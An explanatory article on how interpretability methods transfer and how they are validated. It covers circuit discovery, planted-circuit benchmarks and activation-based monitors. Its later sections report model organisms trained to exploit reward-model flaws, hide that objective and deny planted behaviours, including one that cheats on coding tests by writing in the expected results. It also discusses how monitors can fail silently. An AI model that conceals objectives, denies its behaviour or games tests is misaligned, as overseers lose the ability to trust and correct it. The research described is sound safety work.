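# Testing whether interpretability methods transfer across tasks, architectures and scales

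## What does it mean for an interpretability method to transfer?

An interpretability method transfers if it still gives correct answers when someone applies it to another task, another architecture or a larger model. Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Training sets the network's millions or billions of internal numbers, and nobody writes down what those numbers come to compute. One branch of the field, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the internal parts that produce a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this branch, notes that researchers have developed and evaluated its methods mostly on transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many of the best-known results concern a single task in a model far smaller than those in use today.

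### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, called a logit, for each token that might come next. A token with a higher logit is more probable. The model computes the logits by doing arithmetic on lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in a brain, because they carry the model's processing but a person looking at them cannot easily tell what they encode.

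At each token position the model keeps one running list, the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text, and each layer then makes two additions to it:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, Attn is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and MLP is the output of its multi-layer perceptron. The formulas omit a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, the stream's final value equals the starting encoding plus the outputs of all the components. A researcher can therefore remove or replace one component's contribution and see how the later layers process the altered sum.

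Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can attend to, and their dot product determines how much weight that position gets. The head then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current position's residual stream. An MLP block works on each position separately, multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, passing each resulting number through a nonlinear function and multiplying the result by a second matrix. Roughly, heads route information, while MLP blocks transform it and often retrieve facts.

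### One sentence to try the methods on

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and worked out how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs it. They generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. IOI experiments mostly measure how much this difference changes.

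A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and saying the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found heads that perform each step. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has appeared before. S-Inhibition Heads move that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Including several supporting groups, Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in seven classes. Researchers call such a subset of components, with the connections between them, a circuit.

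### The methods and what they return

Attribution gives each part of the input, or each internal component, a score for its contribution to the output. The simplest versions use a gradient, which measures how fast the logit difference would change if the encoding of one token changed slightly. Attribution returns one score for each word in the IOI sentence, presumably a large one for "Mary" and for the second "John". You can't tell from these scores how the model uses those words. Barez and colleagues also point out that different attribution methods can give quite different scores for the same prediction.

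A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To make one, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, saves the activations at one layer, labels each with the property and trains the classifier to predict the label. For IOI, the property might be which of the two names occurs twice, and training a probe at each layer gives an accuracy for each. High accuracy means that the layer's activations contain the information, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

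Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on one sentence, replaces a single activation with the one from the same place in a run on a different sentence, and measures how the output changes. Wang and colleagues used a variant, path patching, which changes only what a head sends along chosen paths. Their replacement sentences kept the grammar but had three unrelated names, so the patch removed any information about which name was repeated. Patching the direct paths to the output identified a few heads. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, counting from zero) sharply reduced the logit difference. Replacing 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, because those two heads push the output away from the correct answer.

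Exact patching needs a fresh run of the model for every component, which becomes expensive in a large one. Attribution patching is a shortcut:

estimated effect = (activation in the other run − activation in this run) · gradient of the logit difference

Two forward runs and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. On the IOI sentence, the method produces the same kind of list of heads, with estimated effects instead of measured ones. The formula assumes that the network's response is linear, so the estimate can be wrong where the response is nonlinear.

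Circuit discovery assembles such measurements into a circuit. To test a candidate, researchers ablate the components outside it, replacing their outputs with uninformative values, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues found that replacing outputs with zeros gave noisy results, so they used each head's average output over the sentences with three unrelated names. An average over the IOI sentences themselves would have kept some information about the task, because every one of those sentences repeats a name. Their circuit on its own kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Researchers call this closeness between the circuit's output and the model's faithfulness.

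Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the leading explanation is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations. An SAE is a second network, trained separately, that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

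activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, with nearly all of the a's equal to zero

Each d is a direction, and researchers call the dictionary's entries latents. An SAE returns a short list of active latents at each position in the IOI sentence. A person or another model then has to label them, perhaps as "a name that has appeared before".

Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. The direction can come from a probe, an SAE, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of sentences. A steering vector that worked on the IOI sentence would make the model answer "John".

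These outputs support claims of different strength. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts them using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, with a chatbot's refusals as the example. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether the chatbot will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable at that layer. The layer may still not compute refusal, because another concept, encoded earlier, could be driving both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, then the intervention works under the conditions tested. But refusal may have other mechanisms, and the intervention may fail against a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's safety training. The top rung concerns a single case, such as which change would have made the chatbot refuse a particular prompt that got through,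 and the answer applies only to that prompt. On every rung, a claim about new conditions needs separate evidence.

### Three things that can transfer

People use "transfer" for three different claims. Method transfer means that a method gives correct answers when applied from scratch in a new setting, including any fitting it requires. Finding transfer means that a mechanism found in one model or task is also present in another. Tool transfer means that a fitted object, such as a trained probe or a steering direction, still works in the new setting without refitting.

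A thought experiment shows how the last of these can fail while the other two hold. Barez and colleagues observe that a transformer's residual stream has no privileged axes. Suppose we apply the same rotation to every vector in a trained model's residual stream, and adjust the weights that read from the stream and write to it to compensate. Layer normalisation aside, the new network computes what the old one did, in the same way. Every finding about the old network holds for the new one, and a newly trained probe will do as well as the old probe did. But the old probe, carried over unchanged, reads the wrong direction. Two models trained from different random weights differ by more than a rotation, and a probe made for one is not guaranteed to work on the other.

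Findings can also fail to carry over even when the method seems to work. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family. Path patching again identified a small set of heads that directly influenced the output, but not all of them attended to the two names, so the explanation based on Name Mover Heads held only in part.

Claiming that a finding has transferred also requires a rule for when two mechanisms count as the same. The IOI circuit contains induction heads, which researchers already knew from earlier work. When a token repeats, these heads look up what followed it the first time and make that continuation more likely. Inside the IOI circuit they show their familiar attention pattern, but the circuit uses their output as a pointer to the position of the first "John". Whether this is the same mechanism depends on whether the rule compares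 components or their functions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without first stating what it is. Researchers sometimes also extend a claim from the model to the subject matter it models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns against this step and accepts such a mechanism only as a hypothesis for the relevant science to test.

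### Silent failure

Some failures of transfer are easy to see. In the new setting, a probe may score at chance (50%) on a two-way question, an SAE may reconstruct activations badly, or a circuit may keep only a tenth of the model's logit difference. In a silent failure, the method returns a plausible but wrong answer and its usual quality checks look normal.

In the IOI study, patching had shown that the Name Mover Heads write the answer. To check that they had missed no others, Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated, and the team named the eight most influential of these Backup Name Mover Heads. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that the rest learns to work without them. In a network without backups, ablating an important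 part does hurt performance. A researcher who assumed the same here and ran only the ablation would have concluded that the Name Mover Heads hardly matter, and nothing about the experiment would have looked wrong.

This kind of redundancy also makes it hard to show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, expecting the logit difference to fall by about the same amount in both. The circuit passed this test when they removed random heads and when they removed whole classes of heads. But when they searched step by step for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

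Outside the laboratory there may be no third test. Barez and colleagues give the example of a steering vector that stops working without raising an error, so the model behaves as it would have without the vector. A monitor built on SAE latents can miss a dangerous activation in the same way. When it raises no alert, its users can't tell from that alone whether there is nothing to detect or the latents have stopped tracking the concept.

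### Why nobody can look up the right answer

Researchers can test an image classifier against photographs that people have labelled, but there are usually no such labels for the mechanisms inside a network. Those mechanisms are learned in training, and the only way to identify them is with the methods that need checking. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a probe predicts labels it has not seen or whether a circuit reproduces the model's output.

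Several incompatible explanations can pass those checks equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as the field's deepest statistical problem and traces it to underspecification and overdetermination. In underspecification, many different probes or SAE dictionaries fit the same activations, and the data do not favour any of them. In overdetermination, the network contains several pathways that would each suffice, as with the Name Mover Heads and their backups, so a method can find one pathway and appear to have found the whole mechanism. Narrowing the class of permitted explanations helps with underspecification, while overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions. Both problems affect transfer because two explanations that agree on every sentence tested can disagree on the next one, and which of them a researcher publishes may depend on the choice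 of dataset or settings.

When the correct answer is unknown, researchers can build or train a network whose mechanism they know in advance, then check whether the method recovers it. This shows whether the method is right or wrong on that network, which may differ from those that ordinary training produces. An easier check is to run the method on a null model that certainly lacks the mechanism, such as a network with random weights. Attribution, probing, SAEs and even causal analyses have all produced plausible explanations for such networks. A method that finds no mechanism in a null model has avoided one kind of false positive, but it may still miss mechanisms that exist in other networks.

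The remaining option is to repeat the study on other prompts, tasks or models. Agreement is encouraging, but the same method could produce the same error both times. Wang and colleagues tried a small version of this by adding a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, so that both names occurred twice. The circuit they had found works by detecting duplicates, so the model should make more errors on these sentences. It preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. The circuit didn't fully explain these errors, though, because the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", which was absent from the sentences used in the original analysis.

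### Monitors that read activations

These questions were mainly for researchers for years, but they now affect how companies supervise their models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from seeking a complete account of neural networks to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that overseers have relied on reading a model's output, including its written reasoning, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The obvious alternative to reading a model's output is to examine its activations.

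Some of the newest tools turn activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which one language model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly is more urgent because written reasoning may become a poorer guide.

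Every kind of transfer matters for a monitor that looks for signs of misbehaviour inside a model. Developers test the monitor on the examples they have, then run it on conversations that nobody has labelled. For each new model, they must fit the monitor again or hope that the old one still works, and they cannot assume that the new model will show the same internal signs of misbehaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Barez and colleagues advise developers to keep measuring such tools on live data and to attack them deliberately before someone else does. They also recommend adding behavioural safeguards, so that one layer can catch what the other misses.

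## Can methods recover a circuit that was built into the network?

Methods can recover a built-in circuit only in part, even in small transformers where the circuit is known. The best circuit-discovery methods typically rank a true connection above a false one about 98% of the time. But when they are limited to the number of connections in the true circuit, roughly 30 to 40% of their picks are wrong. How well these figures generalize to other networks depends on how the circuit was formed, because a planted circuit can be much easier to find than one that ordinary training produces.

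### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The program is written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language whose operations roughly match the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate operation chooses which positions to look at and averages the values there, as an attention head does.

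One of their examples computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages is_x over the selected positions and gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

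Tracr works out every value that each variable could take, translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head, and arranges these in layers. It also gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. Of the 14 dimensions in this network's stream, twelve encode the token, its position and a constant, and the other two are for is_x and frac_prevs.

The layers run attention, MLP, attention, MLP, but the program needs only the middle two, so the others do nothing. The first MLP writes a 1 into the is_x dimension wherever the token is "x". The head in the second attention layer then compares positions. Its weights multiply the comparison scores by 100 before the softmax, which turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, so the selected positions share the attention almost equally and the rest get almost none. At the last token of "xacx", each of the four positions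 gets about 1/4 of the attention, so the head averages 1, 0, 0, 1 and writes 1/2 into the frac_prevs dimension. A method that works should return only this MLP, this head and the connections that link them to the input and output.

### Why compiled weights are too easy to read

The resulting network is clearly different from an ordinary one. Each variable keeps its own dimensions through every layer, whether or not a layer uses them, and most weights and activations are zero. There is no superposition, so a person can follow the computation by reading the residual stream one dimension at a time. RASP also cannot express computations in which a component makes some tokens slightly more likely and others less likely, as the heads of the IOI circuit do.

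*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) trained a model to translate these weights back into RASP. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs computed the same function as the original, which shows how regular the weights are. An interpretability method could exploit the same regularity and be no use on networks that weren't compiled. Lindner and colleagues therefore call an evaluation on compiled models a "minimum bar" rather than a full validation.

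Variety is also limited because someone has to write each program. For *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 RASP programs with their compiled weights. They had hoped language models would write the programs, but GPT-4-turbo got only 57 of 101 test programs right, even with 20 examples in its prompt and five attempts at each, so people had to write the rest. They recommend the collection for testing methods but not for developing them, because it is small and its weights differ so much from trained ones in sparsity and matrix rank.

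Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more natural by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained one matrix to map between the full stream and a smaller one. The frac_prevs network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. The variables it needed mostly had their own dimensions, while others, such as the position encodings, overlapped, as in superposition.

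After compression, a network that sorts numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original compiled network, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The compiled network stored each number's target position as a category, with one dimension per possible position, while the compressed one seemed to store it as a single quantity. The compiler's description no longer exactly matched the compressed network, and measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

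### Training a network to keep a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) kept the compiled circuits but trained new weights to implement them. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 implement RASP programs, including 59 from TracrBench, and one implements a simplified IOI circuit.

Each new network has more parts than its task requires, with up to four heads per layer where the compiled network usually has one or two. Gupta and colleagues assign each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, and each compiled MLP to the MLP in that layer. The new network's remaining heads are outside the circuit.

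Training uses activation patching, which Gupta and colleagues call interchange intervention. It replaces activations in a run on a base input b with those from a run on a source input s. Suppose b is "xacx" and s is "abca", which contains no "x". If we patch the MLP that computes is_x in the compiled network, the output changes from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to all zeros. The new network should also output all zeros when we patch the MLP that corresponds to it.

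Write M(b; V←s) for the output of model M on b when component V takes its activation from the run on s. The training then minimises three terms:

intervention loss = difference between C(b; V←s) and N(b; V′←s)

strictness loss = difference between y and N(b; U←s)

behaviour loss = difference between y and N(b)

Here C is the compiled network, N is the new one and y is the correct output for b. V is a component of C, V′ is its counterpart in N, and U is a component of N outside the circuit. Training samples the inputs and components at random.

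An earlier method, interchange intervention training (IIT), uses only the intervention and behaviour losses. It never patches components outside the circuit, so they can still take part in the computation. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2 in one of its three components. The assigned component does compute 3x + 2, but the other two compute x and −x, and the network adds all three. The extra terms cancel, so the output is correct, and patching the assigned component also gives the expected output. Both losses are therefore zero, even though patching either of the other components changes the answer, which shows that the stated circuit omits components that affect the output.

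Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a strictness loss, which penalises the network when swapping in a activation from another input at a component outside the circuit changes the output. Such a component can still add a constant to the computation, because the swap leaves a constant unchanged.

### Checking the circuit and the realism

Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main RASP models until they passed every intervention test on held-out inputs. They then patched one component at a time and counted how often the output changed. In most of these models, patching any component of the circuit changed the output every time. Patching a component outside it changed at most 9% of outputs, and usually none. Networks trained with IIT failed this check, because some components outside the circuit had large effects.

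Replacing single activations with their averages confirmed the circuits, but replacing them with zeros (zero ablation) did not. In one model, zeroing a component outside the circuit changed every output. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable.

Ablating everything outside the circuit at once was an even harsher test. When the outside components were set to their average activations, two of the 16 models kept 100% accuracy, but the one that computes the fraction of "x" tokens fell to zero. That model's answer counts as correct only if it is within 0.05 of the true fraction. At a tolerance of 0.25 it got 84% right, but that is a loose tolerance for a quantity between 0 and 1. The strictness loss had patched outside components one at a time, so several of them could still matter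 together. When Gupta and colleagues trained 69 more models, they patched a random half of the outside components together to discourage such backup behaviour.

To judge realism, they trained ordinary transformers on the same tasks and compared their weights with those of the compiled and SIIT networks. For the fraction task, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the histograms of weights, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 6.87 between the compiled and ordinary networks and 0.16 between the SIIT and ordinary ones. This is a weak test, since shuffling a network's weights would destroy the circuit but leave the histogram unchanged.

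Gupta and colleagues also compared how the networks respond to a circuit discovery method, ACDC. They ran it at a range of thresholds, ablated whatever it rejected and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the accuracies of the SIIT networks correlated at 0.80 with those of the ordinary networks, against 0.57 for the compiled ones. The IIT networks scored slightly better than the SIIT networks on both measures of realism (0.12 and 0.86), despite having the wrong circuits. Gupta and colleagues consider these differences too small to support a conclusion, but the scores show that a network can resemble an ordinary one without containing the circuit it is supposed to have.

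### Turning a ranking into a score

Most discovery methods score every component or connection, and researchers must decide how many to keep. Suppose 5 of a network's 20 components belong to the true circuit, and a method ranks those five 1st, 2nd, 4th, 7th and 12th.

If we keep the top five components, three are true. Precision, the share of the kept components that are true, is 3/5. Recall, the share of the true components that we kept, is also 3/5. Keeping the top ten adds one more true component, so recall rises to 4/5 and precision falls to 4/10.

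AUROC requires no cutoff. It measures how often a true component ranks above a false one across all pairs of the two. With 5 true and 15 false components, there are 5 × 15 = 75 pairs. The true components in 1st and 2nd place each rank above all 15 false ones, and the other three rank above 14, 12 and 8. The true component ranks higher in 64 of the 75 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85.

A high AUROC can hide a bad circuit when true components are rare. If a method ranks 100 components and places the only 5 true ones 6th to 10th, each true component ranks above 90 of the 95 false ones, so the AUROC is 0.95. But the top five contain no true components, so precision and recall there are both zero. True components are nearly as rare in the 16 test networks of *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026), where the median planted circuit contains 5.7% of the connections.

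### How the methods did

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 main models:

- ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) works backwards from the output, patches one connection at a time and discards it if the output barely changes.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those experiments with the gradient estimate described earlier, applied to connections.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages gradients over several points between the two runs, which helps where the network's response is not linear.
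- Subnetwork probing (SP) learns by gradient descent which parts to keep, with a penalty for keeping many. It has one version for whole components (node SP) and another for connections (edge SP).

ACDC performed best and EAP performed worst. ACDC's lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). ACDC clearly beat node SP (p = 0.0004), and its lead over edge SP was statistically significant but tiny.

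Earlier work had suggested a different ranking of the methods. The paper that introduced ACDC tested it mainly on circuits that people had found by hand, and SP did about as well. The paper that introduced EAP reported that it outperformed ACDC. But hand-found circuits such as the one for IOI may be incomplete, so a method could score lower for finding real parts of the circuit that people had missed.

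The ranking changed again when Tan and colleagues reran all five methods on 15 InterpBench models and one new one, choosing models whose programs and circuits were not near-copies of each other. The table combines the two studies. Its second column gives the chance that a randomly chosen AUROC from ACDC exceeds one from the named method, where 0.5 means no difference. The last two columns describe circuits with no more connections than the true one.

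| Method | Chance that ACDC scores higher (Gupta and colleagues) | Median AUROC (Tan and colleagues) | Median precision (Tan and colleagues) | Median recall (Tan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | – | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Edge SP | 0.541 | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Node SP | 0.742 | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

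EAP was the weakest method in the 2024 study but scored higher than both versions of SP in the later one. The two studies used partly different networks and different ways of turning scores into circuits, so the cause is hard to isolate. Scoring may explain part of the change, because the AUROCs in the table use every available cutoff, giving ACDC and SP at most 16 settings but EAP and EAP-IG one for each distinct score. When Tan and colleagues compared all the methods at the same ten circuit sizes, EAP-IG ranked first instead of ACDC, so this evidence is not a sound basis for choosing between those two. Their lead over node SP looks more dependable, since it appears in both studies.

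The methods look worse on precision and recall than on AUROC. Each of these networks has only one task and a circuit known in advance, yet a recovered circuit of the right size typically misses over 40% of the true connections.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) also found mostly omissions in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. They counted the connections that each method wrongly added or left out on the 16 main models and the IOI model. EAP-IG averaged 2.98 errors per network and EAP 3.61, and about three-quarters of the errors were missed connections. Such circuits are therefore less reliable as evidence that a component plays no part in a behaviour than as evidence that it plays one.

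### From planted circuits to natural ones

Gupta and colleagues offer InterpBench as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that cannot find the circuit in these small networks will not give faithful results in the largest language models. The argument has some merit, since the networks are tiny and each performs one task with a clean algorithm. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 InterpBench circuits to test whether AI agents can explain what each part of a given circuit does. Those circuits have 163 labelled components in total, an average of just under two each, while the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads.

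But a method can also fail on a planted circuit because of how the circuit was planted. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection. They suggest this could explain the poor results of EAP and SP, which both depend on gradients. If so, the training procedure caused the failure, and the same methods might do better on an ordinary network. Lindner and colleagues had already noted that some methods might rely on features that real models have and compiled ones lack.

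Success is even harder to carry over to natural circuits, because SIIT removes much of what makes them difficult. Gupta and colleagues ran their patching check on GPT-2 small with 10,000 IOI sentences. Patching a component of the published circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, against 0.9% for components outside it, and some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. (These averages leave out the first MLP, which changed almost every answer when patched but had not been examined in the original IOI study.) In the planted IOI model, where each step has a whole layer to itself, the median for circuit components was 99%, and components outside the circuit had essentially no effect. A method that finds the planted circuit may therefore fail on GPT-2 small, where the effects of components inside and outside the circuit are much closer.

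Redundancy, such as the Backup Name Mover Heads, is probably one reason for the small effects in GPT-2. The strictness loss penalizes a network when components outside the intended circuit affect its output, so InterpBench provides little evidence about whether a method works on networks with backup components.

The strictness loss could also make some methods look better than they are. It pushes the components outside the circuit to be constant as far as the task is concerned, whereas in an ordinary language model thousands of components vary with the input for reasons unrelated to the task. This may be why Yin and colleagues did so well with a method that performs no interventions. It uses regression to predict later activations from earlier ones and keeps the strongest links, and it averaged 3.16 errors per network, close to EAP-IG. Correlation may be a good guide to causation when the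 components outside the circuit hardly vary, but a worse one in other networks.

Some methods cannot be tested this way. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders because each model has too few features for the results to mean much.

### Can planted circuits become realistic enough?

To address these shortcomings, *INTERPBENCH* proposes planting circuits in directions of the activation space instead of whole heads, and giving each network many circuits at once, which would introduce competing features and make it possible to test sparse autoencoders. Lindner and colleagues expect better compilers to remove many of Tracr's limitations, though not all.

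This programme is appealing because researchers can make the test networks more realistic one step at a time and check whether a method's score holds up. Gupta and colleagues' results already allow one such comparison, between networks compiled with Tracr and more realistic ones trained with SIIT. ACDC scored at least as well on the compiled version as on the SIIT version for nearly every network when they scored components, and for all but five when they scored connections. The SIIT networks were harder, so it seems reasonable to expect a further drop in natural ones. The benchmark can't show how large that drop would be, though, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still lists the transfer from synthetic benchmarks to naturally trained transformers as an open concern.

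Better engineering may not resolve a tension in this programme. Ordinary training produces a realistic network, but nobody can be certain which algorithm it learned. Forcing an algorithm on the network removes that uncertainty but makes it unclear how the forcing affected the network. Lindner and colleagues ran into the first problem when their compressed sorting network drifted away from its program, and Gupta and colleagues ran into the second with their tiny gradients.

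Progress has also been slower than one would expect from the number of models. Tan and colleagues found that 48 of the 84 InterpBench models built from RASP programs have the same circuits as 8 others, and that one released model is defective. Many of the tasks taken from TracrBench apply a single function to each number, such as squaring it or taking its sine. Tracr turns any such function into an MLP, so different programs can share a circuit. Tan and colleagues also applied SIIT to 30 more TracrBench programs. One program did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left 8.

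Sun and Toneva used compiled programs and SIIT to create networks for comparing interpretations. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark, includes an IOI model also trained with SIIT so that users can compute precision and recall.

Tan and colleagues also used planted circuits as training data. They trained a graph neural network, a model that operates on nodes and connections, to recognise circuits in 25 planted models and then applied it to the 16 test models. Its median AUROC at the ten fixed circuit sizes was 0.946, but its precision at the true circuit's size was only 0.534. Because the method learns from planted circuits, anything peculiar to them can affect the method itself as well as its score. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to planted circuits and leave larger, naturally trained models to future work.

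## Can methods find a behaviour that training planted?

Methods often find a planted behaviour, but their success rate depends heavily on how researchers planted it. In one comparison, a tool identified the hidden quirk 41% of the time in models trained directly to have it. The tool identified the same quirk 16% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers, though these models showed it about as often.

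A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to behave in a certain way, such as flattering users or hiding a secret word. The term comes from biology, where it refers to a species studied as a stand-in for others. A tool passes the test if it helps an investigator who has not been told the behaviour to identify it. This is a looser test than a planted circuit, which shows whether a method gets the mechanism right, because only the model's behaviour is known. But researchers can run it on language models with 70 billion parameters instead of tiny purpose-built networks.

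### Trojans in image classifiers

An early version of the test used trojans, which are links between a trigger in the input and a wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier by retraining it on some mislabelled pictures. Four trojans had a pasted patch such as a smiley as the trigger, four had a texture such as wood grain spread over the whole image, and four had an ordinary object in the scene. For example, photographs that contained a fork were labelled "cicada".

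Casper and colleagues then tested nine feature-synthesis tools, which generate images that push the classifier towards a chosen output. If the images generated for "cicada" look like forks, a viewer can identify the trigger. The team asked 1,000 people to pick each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single tool raised people's overall success rate above 50%, and none worked for the textures. The team also tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch, and most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating it.

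These scores may still overstate how well the methods work. Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and output, so real bugs could be much harder to find.

### Auditing games

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) extended the test to a language model and a subtler behaviour. Four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. The investigated model had first been trained on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit the flaws and conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the objective. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) had also been trained on the synthetic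 documents, which helped the interpretability work somewhat.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) later copied this organism using the same documents but a different base model, Llama 3.3 70B. It also replaced the later training stages with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Marks and colleagues had extracted information about the flaws by having their model write the user's next message, which worked in 1.2% of samples, or continue a third-person description of the assistant, which worked in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the copy.

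An SAE trained on the original Llama did better. One latent was active when the copy exploited several different flaws, but it was also active on chemistry and other technical text. Nobody ran a full audit of the copy, so it is unclear whether a team would have noticed this latent among thousands of others.

People can't replay such a game once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the investigator's job to an AI agent and built 56 organisms for it to examine. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism towards AI regulation. For each behaviour they trained four models, two on chat transcripts that demonstrate it and two on documents that describe it. The models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the team then trained them to deny it,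 either by having them imitate evasive answers or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

The agent could chat with an organism, use one extra tool and submit ten guesses. With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools did not look inside the model at all. They used a second model to write many varied prompts, and the most successful, which had the organism continue raw text, raised the success rate to 58.0%. The value of the five tools that read or changed activations depended on the training:

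| How the organism learned the behaviour | How it learned to deny it | Change in success with activation-based tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Penalties for confessing | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Penalties for confessing | −3.8 points |

A benchmark made only of organisms from the first row would have given a favourable and misleading picture of these tools.

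Low scores in the other rows do not always mean that a tool found nothing. One organism cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE's active latents included one for the format of competitive-programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. When the agent steered organisms with a direction meant to make them more honest, they often confessed to misbehaviour they did not have. These false confessions looked just like true ones, and the agent followed them. Its success rate fell to 22.3%.

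### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

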